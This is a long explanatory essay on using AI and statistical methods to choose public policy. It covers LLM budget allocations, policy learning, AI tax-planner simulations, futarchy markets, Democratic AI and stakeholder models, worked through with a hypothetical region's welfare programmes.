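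The comparison with actual spending has a flaw. The reference figures cover pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing, which together take up nearly the whole budget, but the models also had to allocate money to education, justice, the environment and other areas missing from the reference. Some of the shortfall in pensions was therefore unavoidable, but not all of it. If a fifth of the money had gone to the extra areas and the models had divided the rest as governments do, pensions would still have received 32% to 36%.

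The layout of the budget form may explain more. Pensions had only 5 of the 72 items, while housing had 7 and health had 11. A model with no social policy priorities might spread the money evenly over the items, which would produce the first column of figures below.

| Area | Even split over 72 items | Average of the models | Reference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 6.9% | 14–15% | 40–45% |
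| Health | 15.3% | about 19% | about 27.5% |
| Employment | 9.7% | about 11% | about 5.5% |
| Housing | 9.7% | about 9% | about 2% |

In all four areas, the models' average is closer to an even split than to real spending. GPT-4o's share for pensions is only about one point above an even split. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect public debate, where housing and unemployment get more attention than pensions. That may be true, but they didn't examine the training data, and the prompt mentioned these problems. A simple test would be to divide pensions into 15 items instead of 5 and see whether their share rises.

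Whether it is an error to depart from actual spending depends on what the budget is for. GPT-4o's proposal would be disastrous as a plan for next year, because it would cut pensions by about four-fifths for people who had paid contributions and could not go back to work. But if it is an opinion about how a country should spend its money, it isn't wrong merely because governments spend differently. Existing budgets reflect old promises and the influence of large groups of voters, and an audit is supposed to question both. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán propose adjusting models to match real budgets, which would make the models' proposals more practical but would also make past priorities the objective.

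The researchers sensibly conclude that such models can offer alternatives for experts to discuss but should not set budgets. A model's priorities matter even in that limited role, because people in experiments shifted their own allocations towards those of a biased model.

### Newer models and a more direct test

Developers have released more capable models since these tests, and newer models may allocate differently. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, September 2026) includes a later model, GPT-5.6-Terra, but addresses a different question. It gave models puzzles that 150 people had already answered. In each puzzle, four pirates divide ten items of treasure, and the model, playing one of them, says whether it finds its share acceptable or would rather swap with another pirate.

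GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, compared with 67% for Phi-4-14B, a much smaller model. The models tended to be stricter than people. They were especially likely to accept a division when nobody preferred another pirate's share, but less likely than people to accept one that fell slightly short of that. They almost never agreed to a swap that would help another pirate but leave the model itself worse off, although some people did. The models decided on different grounds when asked "would you swap?" instead of "is this acceptable?"

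Agreement with people is an imperfect measure here because people often disagreed about the same division. A model that always gives the most common answer would score well without reflecting the views of people who answered differently. The two models that Han and colleagues trained on the human answers largely did this. The study also provides little evidence about how a model would divide resources among other people, since accepting a share for oneself is a different task.

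A council that wanted to know a model's welfare weights could measure them more directly. It could describe programmes B and C, state their effects in the prompt, and vary how much B helps each member of group 1. If the model switches from C to B once that gain passes *g* points, its weight on group 1 is

w = 0.7 ÷ (g − 0.6)

A switch at 1.3 points means a weight of 1, and a switch at 0.95 means a weight of 2. The prompt states every effect, so the model has less room for mistaken beliefs than officials or the allocators in the other tests had. The council should repeat the test with the programmes in a different order, new names for the groups and a sterner tone. If the switching point moves each time, the model has no stable weight for the council to approve, so the council will have to set one itself.

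## Estimating what each policy would do and searching for the best one

In practice, someone has to estimate the effects shown as facts in the region's table. Even if programme B would add a point of life satisfaction for each member of group 1, records of how people's lives have gone can easily make it look as if the programme lowers life satisfaction.

### How records mislead

Suppose a neighbouring region already runs a mental health service like programme B and surveys 10,000 residents. These figures are invented.

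| Residents | Used the service | Their average score | Did not use it | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 1,500 | 5 | 500 | 4 |
| Not in distress | 500 | 7 | 7,500 | 7 |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 5.5 | 8,000 | 6.8 |

Among people in distress, those who used the service are a point more satisfied than those who didn't, and among everyone else there is no difference. Yet users overall are 1.3 points less satisfied than non-users, because distress makes people both less satisfied and more likely to seek help. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when something that affects who gets a treatment also affects the outcome. An official who mistook an accurate forecast of users' low scores for the service's effect would close a service that helps people in distress.

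Comparing people within each row works only if users and non-users are alike in every other way that matters. People in distress who seek help might also have more supportive families, in which case the true effect is smaller than one point. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns people by chance, regardless of their families. With ordinary records, analysts have to assume that they have measured every confounder, and they can't tell from the data whether they have.

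### Choosing who gets a treatment

If the within-row comparisons are right, having everyone use the service would add an average of 0.2 points per person. People in distress would gain one point and the rest nothing, so offering it to everyone would waste most of the places. Policy learning uses such differences to choose a rule for who gets a treatment, which is economists' term for any intervention.

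Kitagawa and Tetenov (2017), in *Who should be treated?*, proposed a method called empirical welfare maximisation. Analysts list the rules that a government would accept, estimate the average outcome under each one, and choose the rule with the highest estimate. For a rule that treats everyone in a set G, the estimate is

W(G) = (1/n) × Σ [ YᵢDᵢ ÷ e(Xᵢ) × 1{Xᵢ in G} + Yᵢ(1 − Dᵢ) ÷ (1 − e(Xᵢ)) × 1{Xᵢ not in G} ]

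Σ means adding up over all n people in the data. Yᵢ is person i's outcome, Xᵢ is what the analysts know about her, and Dᵢ is 1 if she got the treatment and 0 if she didn't. The propensity score e(Xᵢ) is the chance that someone with the same Xᵢ got the treatment. 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

The formula counts only people who got what the rule would have given them. Dividing by the propensity score makes up for the people left out. If a quarter of people with some characteristic got the treatment, each treated person counts as four people.

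A trial with eight residents shows the arithmetic:

| Residents | Chance of getting the service | Scores with it | Scores without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distress | 1/2 | 6, 5 | 4, 5 |
| Not in distress | 1/4 | 7 | 7, 8, 9 |

Under the rule "treat only people in distress", the formula uses the two treated people in the first row and the three untreated people in the second:

(6 ÷ ½ + 5 ÷ ½ + 7 ÷ ¾ + 8 ÷ ¾ + 9 ÷ ¾) ÷ 8 = 6.75

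Treating everyone and treating nobody both score 6.25, and treating only people who are not in distress scores 5.75. But only one person in the second row got the service. If she had answered 9 instead of 7, treating everyone would have had the highest score, 7.25.

Real datasets are larger, but a rule with enough conditions can divide any dataset into groups this small. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore limit how complex the rules can be. They prove that the average shortfall from the best rule on the list shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate. Quadrupling the data therefore halves the guaranteed limit on the shortfall. Governments often want simple rules anyway, because the law may forbid the use of some characteristics and officials have to explain who qualifies.

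Kitagawa and Tetenov tried the method on a randomised study of job training in the United States. Their rules assigned people to training based only on education and previous earnings. The outcome was earnings over the following 30 months, minus $774 for each person assigned to training.

| Rule | Share trained | Estimated gain per person | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train everyone | 100% | $385 | −$259 to $1,028 |
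| Best pair of cut-offs | 83% | $687 | −$71 to $1,445 |
| Best weighted score | 90% | $712 | −$107 to $1,532 |
| Flexible regression | 69% | $1,257 | None reported |

All three intervals include zero, so the study can't rule out that training nobody would have been just as good. The flexible regression has the largest estimated benefit, but it selects scattered groups of people that would be hard to define in a clear public rule.

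The study also shows that the choice of statistical method can determine who gets priority. Using the same data and the same two characteristics, an ordinary linear regression prioritized people with higher past earnings, while the best weighted score prioritized people with lower past earnings.

### Learning from ordinary records

Most governments have many more records than trials, and the propensity score in those records is usually unknown. Kitagawa and Tetenov's guarantee becomes weaker when analysts have to estimate it. Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, recovered the 1/√n rate, at least for large samples, by giving each person a score that combines two kinds of estimate:

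Γᵢ = m₁(Xᵢ) − m₀(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ − e(Xᵢ)) ÷ [e(Xᵢ)(1 − e(Xᵢ))] × (Yᵢ − predicted Yᵢ)

Here m₁ and m₀ are a model's predictions of the person's outcome with and without the treatment. Their difference is the predicted effect, and the rest of the formula corrects it using the model's error on the observed outcome. Suppose the model predicts 5.5 with the service and 4.5 without it for everyone in distress in the eight-person trial. The person who got the service and answered 6 has a score of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, and the one who got it and answered 5 has a score of 0. The average is 1, which matches the effect in that row. The chosen rule is the one whose treated people have the highest total score.

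Statisticians call this score doubly robust because in large samples its average is correct if either the predictions or the propensity scores are. Machine learning can supply both. Athey and Wager's method also works for small changes in an amount, such as a price, and for data in which an unmeasured confounder affects who gets treated. In the second case, analysts need an instrument, something that changes who gets treated and affects the outcome only through the treatment. A randomly mailed invitation could be one. Without an instrument, no formula can correct for an unmeasured confounder such as a supportive family.

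### The AI Economist

All these methods need data on people who have already had the treatment. No such data exist for a tax schedule that nobody has tried. Taxes also affect, through prices and wages, people who don't pay them. Some researchers therefore build an artificial economy and search for good policies there.

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) simulates four workers who gather wood and stone, trade them, and earn coins by building houses. Workers differ in building skill, and their actions take effort. A planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each of ten tax years and divides the revenue equally among the workers. It can see what the workers own but not how skilled they are.

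The workers and the planner all learn by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that bring a higher reward. Workers get a reward for coins, minus the effort of earning them. The planner's reward is the product of equality and productivity:

equality = 1 − N ÷ (N − 1) × Gini index
productivity = total income of all N workers

Equality is 1 if everyone has the same amount and 0 if one worker has everything. Zheng and colleagues chose this objective themselves, whereas Democratic AI, a later system, learned from people's votes.

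Training the planner and the workers at the same time is unstable. The planner begins with almost random taxes, and workers who face very high rates may learn to stop working before they discover which activities pay. The researchers therefore trained the workers without taxes first, then gradually raised the maximum rate from 10% to 100%.

Compared with no taxes, the planner raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%, so the product rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). Its product was also 16% higher than that of the strongest alternative, a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001:

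tax rate = (1 − g) ÷ (1 − g + a × e)

This gives the tax rate on an extra pound earned at a given income. Here *g* is the average welfare weight of people who earn more than that, and *a* reflects how many people earn about that much compared with how many earn more. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which incomes rise when the share that people keep after tax rises by 1%.

The elasticity was very hard to estimate. In a revised version of the study (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), an ordinary regression on the simulated data gave an estimate of about 0.87, but the Saez formula produced the best results with a value of about 3. One reason is that workers affect one another. When the most skilled worker faced a higher tax, that worker bought less wood and stone, and the incomes of the least skilled fell. With *g* at 0.4 and *a* at 1.5, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers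 the tax rate from 31% to 12%.

The revised study used the Saez formula with whichever elasticity worked best. The planner's advantage was then 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. In a simpler economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner found nearly the same rates as the formula, which is good evidence that the learning method works.

The rates it chose in the main economy would be hard to defend in a parliament. They were highest on incomes equivalent to about $39,000 to $160,000 and lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues say the economy is too complex for them to explain such schedules intuitively.

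They also tested one learned schedule on people. Americans recruited online played in groups of four, spending five minutes under each tax system and earning a cash bonus for doing well. The AI schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, so its 16% advantage did not hold with human players. It beat every alternative on a second measure, which gives more weight to players with fewer coins. Each result comes from 50 to 60 games.

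The researchers had to turn off trading for the human players and shrink the tax brackets to a third of their size, because people produced less than the simulated workers. Some players also blocked others from reaching wood and stone or trapped them in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do. Zheng and colleagues said in 2020 that they did not endorse using the schedule in the real economy, and said in 2022 that their results were not ready for use as policy.

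### Language models as taxpayers

Newer simulations replace these workers with language models that play people with jobs, ages and opinions. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a small Llama model to simulate 100 workers who decide how many hours to work. Their earning power follows the distribution of incomes in a large American census survey. Another copy of the model acts as the planner, receiving a record of earlier tax rates and their results and then proposing changes.

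With the seven American tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised the simulation's welfare measure by 93% over the actual US rates. A search that started from the planner's schedule and tried nearby rates found one that raised it by 114%. In a version with three brackets and strictly rational workers, a Saez schedule also did better than the planner's, although the study's abstract reports improvements over Saez solutions.

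The 93% depends heavily on the size of a penalty that the researchers chose. In that version, workers judge whether they are satisfied with their taxes, and those who aren't lose a fixed amount of welfare. The researchers set the penalty so that being one bracket out of line halves a worker's welfare. In their example, the final schedule removes nearly all of one worker's penalty. Much of the measured gain may therefore come from satisfying simulated workers whose opinions the researchers and the model wrote.

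*TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 50 households over 120 months. A language model determined how much each household worked and spent, and another set taxes. For the first 40 months, the tax-setting model did no better than the US system or the Saez formula, but later it achieved the best combination of equality and average wealth. Inflation, which was not part of the model's objective, settled at about 8%, higher than under the Saez formula.

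The two families of simulation would give a finance ministry opposite advice about whether taxes reduce output. The economy without taxes always had the highest productivity in the AI Economist, but in TaxAgent it had the lowest, along with unemployment above 10%. The studies define productivity differently, as total income in one and average wealth in the other.

The main results of both language-model studies lack a test of whether real people respond to taxes as the simulated people do. Karten and colleagues show that their simulated workers' earning power closely matches American data, but they had fitted it to those data. They also drew each worker's characteristics, such as age and occupation, separately, so the combinations are only roughly realistic.

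A simulation can match the current population and still get the effect of a policy wrong. A model of the region could reproduce the average life satisfaction of 6.6 exactly, yet wrongly predict that programme C would lower it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about LLMs.

Work from 2026 has begun to pay more attention to validation, but the evidence does not yet support its ambitions. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) proposes using language models to predict how people would respond to new policies, such as whether a carbon tax would make them drive less. *PolicySim* (2026) compared its simulated users with real Twitter posts and behaviour, but it models a social network rather than an economy.

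*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared language models with people in games where each player gains by letting others cooperate. Simulated groups could produce results like those of human groups even though the individual players did not behave like people. The paper concludes that such simulations cannot currently replace human experiments, but may help to explore new conditions once researchers have checked them against human data. A simulation that matches group results but not individual behavior may fail to predict the effects of a policy that changes how individuals behave.

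*GPS-Bench* (2026) is a more demanding test. It reconstructs what public records showed before a real policy decision, asks a model to predict the outcome, and compares the prediction with what happened. The paper notes that researchers have rarely scored policy simulations this way.

### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are unreliable for predicting the effects of new policies, because people change their behaviour when the rules change. This is called the Lucas critique. Suppose people drink less in towns where bars close at midnight, and the region forecasts the effect of programme C from that pattern. Once its own bars must close early, residents may start drinking sooner, buy alcohol from shops or gamble on their phones. The forecast would then be wrong even if the analysts had removed all confounding from the old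 data.

Trials can have the same problem. Athey and Wager point out that patients may follow a treatment more faithfully when their own doctor prescribes it than when a trial assigns it at random. Likewise, bar owners might put up with early closing for six months but sell their bars if it became permanent.

Zheng and colleagues say that the AI Economist is not subject to the Lucas critique, because its simulated workers adapt to whatever taxes the planner sets. This is an advantage over projecting old patterns forward. The workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income, a strategy nobody had programmed.

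But the simulated agents could adapt only in the ways their designers allowed. They could not hide income or move abroad, and their goals never changed. Such a simulation allows behaviour to change, but it still depends on the programmers having correctly described what people want and can do. That description can easily be wrong, as the human players showed when they trapped their rivals in corners.

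Language models add a wider range of motives, but they learned them from text that people wrote under existing laws. When given an unfamiliar policy, they may repeat what people said about older ones. Karten and colleagues suggest that elections in their simulation reduce this problem, because the rules can then change along with the economy. In one run with three workers, two kept voting each other into power and left the third about 25% worse off. This outcome resembles real politics, but it doesn't show that the simulated workers would respond to a tax as real voters do. A better test would be to predict a trial's result with the simulation before anyone has seen it.

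### How small an error changes the choice

Programme C's lead over A is so narrow that almost any of these problems could reverse it. The original table assumes that limits on alcohol and gambling cost each member of group 3 0.20 points. If the true cost is 0.25, C produces

20,000 × 0.6 + 60,000 × 0.3 − 20,000 × 0.25 = 25,000 WELLBYs

and A wins with 25,200. The two programmes tie at a cost of 0.24, so an error of 0.04 points on a 0 to 10 scale is enough to remove C's lead.

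No trial in the region could measure the difference precisely enough. C's lead of 800 WELLBYs is only 0.008 points per resident. Suppose that answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the region could somehow assign individuals to A or C at random, with n people in each group. The standard error of the difference between the two averages, which measures the typical error due to chance, would be

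2 × √(2 ÷ n)

For a lead of 0.008 to be twice the standard error, n would have to be 500,000, so the trial would need a million people, ten times the region's population. Even if residents' earlier answers explained half of the variation, it would need half a million. But C's lead over B is 0.06 points per resident, which a trial with about 9,000 people in each group could detect.

The more policies a system searches, the more it tends to overestimate the effect of the one it picks. Suppose it compares policies that would each produce exactly 25,000 WELLBYs, and its estimates have a standard error of 2,000. The highest of ten estimates will be about 28,100 on average, and the highest of 1,000 will be about 31,500. The winner looks better than the others only because its estimate has the largest positive error. Analysts can detect the overestimate by estimating the winner's effect again with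 data that the search did not use.

They can also shrink each estimate towards the average, moving the noisiest ones furthest. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews recent work showing that this can lead to better choices than using noisy estimates unadjusted, both when governments adjust many policies at once and when they divide aid among poor households.

### Deciding under uncertainty

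A government can choose cautiously by picking the policy with the best lower bound instead of the best estimate. Opocher describes one such method, which subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each estimate. Suppose C's estimated total is 26,000 with a standard error of 2,000, and A's is 25,200 with a standard error of 1,000. A's standard error is smaller because many places have already improved their buses. With a multiple of 1.64, C's lower bound is 22,720 and A's is 23,560, so the region chooses A.

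This protects the region from expensive surprises, but it favours familiar policies over new ones. It may also disfavour policies for small groups, because surveys measure their effects less precisely.

Requiring statistical significance is far more cautious than most officials probably realise. Opocher explains a result by Tetenov that a government that adopts a new policy only if its benefit is significant at the 5% level acts as if the loss from adopting a bad policy mattered about 102 times as much as an equal loss from missing a good one. At the 1% level, the ratio is about 970. A government that cared equally about both losses would, in large samples, adopt any policy with an estimated benefit above zero. The right ratio depends on what is at stake and how easily the government could reverse the policy, so it is partly a value judgement.

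Trials can be designed to choose between policies as well as to measure an effect. In one method that Opocher reviews, researchers first divide people equally between two policies and measure how much outcomes vary under each. They then assign more people to the policy with more variable outcomes. If the standard deviation is 3 points under policy C and 2 under policy A, C gets 60% of the people in the second stage.

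Results from a trial in another region may not carry over. Under some assumptions, allowing for a difference between the two regions lowers every policy's estimated welfare by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, but Opocher notes that the ranking can change under others. Analysts should therefore say which groups they think might respond differently, and by how much.

For policies that cover whole areas, a government can stage the rollout. Mexico did this with PROGRESA when it chose at random which villages would start first. The region could divide itself into 20 districts and begin programme C in ten of them, also chosen at random. If district averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points for unrelated reasons, the standard error of the comparison is

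0.3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.13

Twice that is 0.27, about the same as C's expected effect of 0.26 points per resident. The rollout might therefore be just enough to show that C helps, but not that it is better than A. Surveying the districts beforehand and comparing changes would make the estimate more precise. Residents could also travel to districts where the bars stay open late, so the comparison might miss some of the effect of region-wide limits.

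Before it starts, the council should decide which results would make it stop and which groups it will check separately. It should publish its estimates with their ranges, the number of policies the system searched, and the cost to group 3 at which A overtakes C. If A and C remain too close to separate, the council could reasonably choose the one easier to undo. It can restore late opening hours in a week, but it cannot easily recover money spent on a new tram line.

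## Dividing the decision between the public and the system

Good estimates of each programme's effects don't determine who should choose between the programmes. A common suggestion is that the public should choose the goals and a technical method should find the means of reaching them, because residents know what they care about but few could estimate the effect of a licensing law. Researchers have turned this idea into several designs, which differ in what the public has to do.

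### Voting on values and betting on policies

The economist Robin Hanson built a whole form of government on this division and named it futarchy. Hanson (2007), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, argues that democracies fail largely because they don't gather enough of the available information, and that betting markets gather it better than any other institution. Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. Traders bet on how high welfare will be with and without a proposed policy. The policy becomes law if the market clearly estimates that

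E[W | N] > E[W | Q]

where W is measured welfare, N is the new policy and Q is the status quo. E[W | N] is the welfare that traders expect if the government adopts the policy.

Suppose the region defines W as average life satisfaction divided by 10, which is 0.66 today. A contract on programme C pays W dollars if the region adopts C. If it doesn't, the trade is cancelled and the buyer gets her money back. Traders who believed the original table would pay 68.60 cents for this contract, 68.52 cents for one on A, and 66 cents for one on doing nothing. The market could show that either programme beats doing nothing, but the 0.08-cent gap between A and C would hardly count as clear.

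Hanson suggests starting with GDP and adding measures such as lifespan, leisure and happiness. Representatives could also measure welfare separately for each group and weight the results. He notes that different weights could lead to affirmative action or to discrimination.

Hanson cites as evidence for markets a study in which markets came closer than major opinion polls to the results of American presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. Gelman (2005), in *Questions about Futarchy*, calls this comparison a little misleading because a poll is a snapshot, not a forecast. At Hewlett-Packard, markets beat the official forecasts of printer sales in six of eight cases. Neither comparison tests whether markets can estimate a policy's effects.

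### Whether prices reveal causes

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that conditional prices can't reliably show what a policy causes. The price of a contract on a policy reflects everything traders would infer from the policy's adoption. If a council expands mental health services only when it privately expects a recession, traders will price the contract low even if the services help. This is the same confounding that made users of the neighbouring region's service look worse off than everyone else.

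Letting the market make the decision doesn't automatically solve the problem. In Dynomight's example, traders bet on two coins, and the organiser flips only the coin with the more expensive contracts. Each contract on that coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and bets on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. A is slightly better, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which side it lands on before the market closes. If it is heads, B's price will rise, B will be flipped and they will win, while if it is tails, B's price will fall, A will be flipped and they will get their money back.

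Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, revealing coin B's nature 24 hours before the close. They had priced B far above A, as Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, recounts. Dynomight acknowledged that the prices did reflect causes by the time the market closed, but then proposed a version in which the market might close before traders learned B's nature. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals B's nature. B's contracts then pay out in 59% of cases and are void in 20.5%, so they should cost

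0.59 ÷ 0.795 ≈ 74 cents

compared with 60 cents for A. B would still cost more if its chance of heads were only 43%, so the market could choose a much worse option.

Hanson accepts that both versions produce badly biased prices. He considers the flaw minor because it arises only when someone decides using information that appeared after traders set the prices. A government can avoid this by announcing exactly when it will decide and by letting officials with inside knowledge trade. If the timing is uncertain, it can hold a market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option.

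*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog, also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the policies that the market would have approved. When approval looks almost certain, most of the remaining chance of rejection is then random, so contracts on the status quo no longer reflect bad news that might have stopped the policy. The government loses one approved policy in 20 this way, and contracts on adoption may still be biased.

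The dispute is now about whether the price reflects traders' scattered knowledge before the decision is made. Traders can learn something new from an approval only if it doesn't. Suppose they expect the region to approve an expensive tram line only when the local economy is strong. A contract on the tram could then cost more than one on the status quo even if the tram helped nobody. Dynomight advises treating such prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence among several, whereas Hanson wants the market to determine the decision.

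### Who can move the price

Hanson argues that manipulators, who bet for reasons other than information, attract better-informed traders who profit by correcting the distorted price. Manipulation can therefore even make prices more accurate, and he cites laboratory experiments that support this. He also argues that a market with power over important policies won't stay short of traders, because interested parties on both sides will want to trade. A rich person who bets without good information will lose money, and the government could limit how much each person may stake.

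Void bets weaken this defence. Gambling companies would want programme C rejected, and could sell contracts on it until the price fell below that of the status quo. If they succeeded, the region would reject C, the trades would be void and the companies would lose only the cost of tying up their money. Traders who bought the contracts because they knew C was good would also earn nothing. Hanson concedes that people may have too little incentive to back unlikely proposals, though he says there should always be some chance that others will join them before the deadline.

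*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can raise the price of approval without creating matching value. It concludes that futarchy markets currently need human reviewers to screen proposals. But reviewers could let their own harmful proposals through and block other people's, so the system would again depend on trusting a few officials.

### What the trials have tested

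Cryptocurrency organisations have run most of the recent trials. MetaDAO, a platform launched in November 2023, had hosted 62 futarchy decisions for nine organisations by the time of a research report that Coinlive republished. These organisations can measure welfare by the price of their own token. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* points out that this helps only with decisions big enough to move the price.

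In 2025, the blockchain network Optimism compared projects chosen by forecasters in a market with projects chosen by its grants council. Each group chose five projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens, according to its *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. The goal was to increase the value of assets users deposited in applications across a group of related networks. After about three months, deposits had grown more in the forecasters' projects. But Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the projects' earlier growth seemed to explain their later growth, and the sample was too small for firm conclusions. The forecasters may therefore have been good at spotting projects that would have grown without the tokens.

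It also greatly overestimated the amount. A commenter on Optimism's forum noted that the predicted rise was about $239 million and the actual rise about $31 million, and that changes in asset prices or exchange rates might account for part of the result. The forecasters used play money, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the risk of losing real money would make them forecast more carefully.

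None of these trials involved a government or a welfare measure that a whole population had voted on. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) warns that even when members approve the use of futarchy in a routine vote, a few people may determine the values built into a particular decision.

### Learning a rule that people will vote for

Under futarchy, people define welfare before they see what follows from the definition. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, had people vote after experiencing the results. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, they trained a system to find a way of sharing money that most players of a game would vote for.

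Four people played each game. In every round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. Players decided how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among them. Suppose the players received 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins, the richer player put in 5, and the others put in everything they had. The fund of 17 coins would grow to 27.2, and three familiar rules would divide it as follows.

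| Rule | Basis for sharing the fund | Richer player | Each other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Proportion of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under equal shares, players can keep their own coins and still receive a share of what others contribute, so contributions fell over time. The libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player in this example gets back less than the 5 coins she put in, and real players in her position had little reason to contribute more.

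Koster and colleagues used data from about 4,000 earlier participants to train neural networks that imitated human players. Another network then learned to divide the fund to win the most votes from these simulated players. In the final tests, people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted. If a rule got three of the four votes, the group had a 75% chance of playing under it again for money, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

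| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,768 | 54% |
| Rule trained on simulated selfish players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

The main experiments had 4,776 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States. The study's main text gives the third total as 1,744, but its breakdown by endowment adds up to 1,768. The AI's rule also won 63% of the votes against human referees, who had trained for up to an hour and earned £2 per vote.

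The winning rule largely followed the liberal egalitarian one, but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It won 64.5% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule when everyone began with 10 coins, but only 43.5% when the poorer players began with 2.

The minority in this game was protected because it was rich and the others needed its money, as the results of the rule trained on selfish players show. When endowments were unequal, that rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who had three quarters of the votes. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, and the rule lost the vote even in these groups.

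Group 1 has no such leverage. A system that learned to win votes in the region would recommend A, which wins easily but gives group 1 nothing. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at a minority's expense. They mention adding constraints to protect particular groups, but don't test or recommend this.

The choice of constraint could decide the result. If the region ruled out any programme that does nothing for group 1, only B and C would remain, and C would win by 60,000 votes to 40,000. If it instead ruled out any programme that makes a group worse off, that would exclude C, which harms group 3, and A would win again. Both constraints sound like reasonable ways to protect a minority, but here the first protects group 1 and the second protects group 3.

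Penalising low contributors also makes more sense in the game than in a country, because every player could contribute half her coins, whereas some citizens can't work. Koster and colleagues present their method as a way to develop proposals for elected representatives to accept or reject.

### Giving each group its own model

Regulators already hear from the people their rules affect, but a well-organised industry can make its case more easily than scattered residents can. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) proposes giving each group of stakeholders its own AI model. People would enter their preferences through a website or an app, and their group's model would learn what the group wants. The system would then combine the groups' preferences using a published rule from social choice theory and recommend a regulation.

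Hofweber and colleagues illustrate the choice of voting rule with a decision about where to put several polluting power plants. If everyone has an equal vote, most residents will choose to put all the plants in one neighbourhood, provided it isn't their own. If votes count in proportion to how badly each person would suffer, that neighbourhood may have enough influence to prevent this.

The same change of rule would reverse the region's choice between A and C. A wins if all votes count equally. If residents' votes instead count in proportion to how much life satisfaction they stand to gain or lose, group 1 casts 20,000 × 0.6 = 12,000 votes for C, while groups 2 and 3 cast 60,000 × 0.02 + 20,000 × 0.5 = 11,200 for A. C wins by 800, the same as its lead in WELLBYs, because weighting votes this way gives the utilitarian sum. The weighted vote therefore needs the same comparisons of welfare between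 people as that sum does.

In this design, the regulator could reject the recommendation, and the law might require her to publish her reasons. When facts or values changed, the system could recalculate and alert her that an old rule no longer had the same support, which would be useful because regulators seldom reopen a rule without outside pressure. Publishing the method for combining residents' views would also let residents check whether their views had counted.

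But nobody has built such a system for regulation. Someone would have to decide which groups get a model, and an industry split into five groups could have five models representing it instead of one. An app would miss many of the people surveys miss. Hofweber and colleagues reject a single large language model as too opaque, but a separate model for each group could also misrepresent its members. The method for combining the groups' preferences would be easy to explain even if those preferences were wrong.

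### Negotiating standards instead of adding up preferences

Futarchy, Democratic AI and the stakeholder models are all attempts to find a better way of combining people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that combined preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. One reason is that people's answers depend on the question. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but also think that it shouldn't do so. Combining only their answers about enjoyment would leave out that objection.

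Another objection is that people may have no single scale for comparing everything they value, let alone one they share with others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also consider it impractical for one system to work out what everyone prefers and plan for everyone. They expect that companies and states would not build an impartial planner even if they could, and that an attempt would probably concentrate power and impose its creators' values.

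They would rather have the people affected by an AI system negotiate standards for its particular role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming others. Each person should be able to see a justification that she could not reasonably reject. In the copyright case, this might mean giving authors a veto, whatever most readers want.

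For the region, the parties might agree that no programme may leave a group worse off without compensation. This standard would require changes to C but would not determine whether to choose A or B. Standards can rule out bad options without a complete ranking, which makes them easier to agree on, but a council with one budget must still pick a programme.

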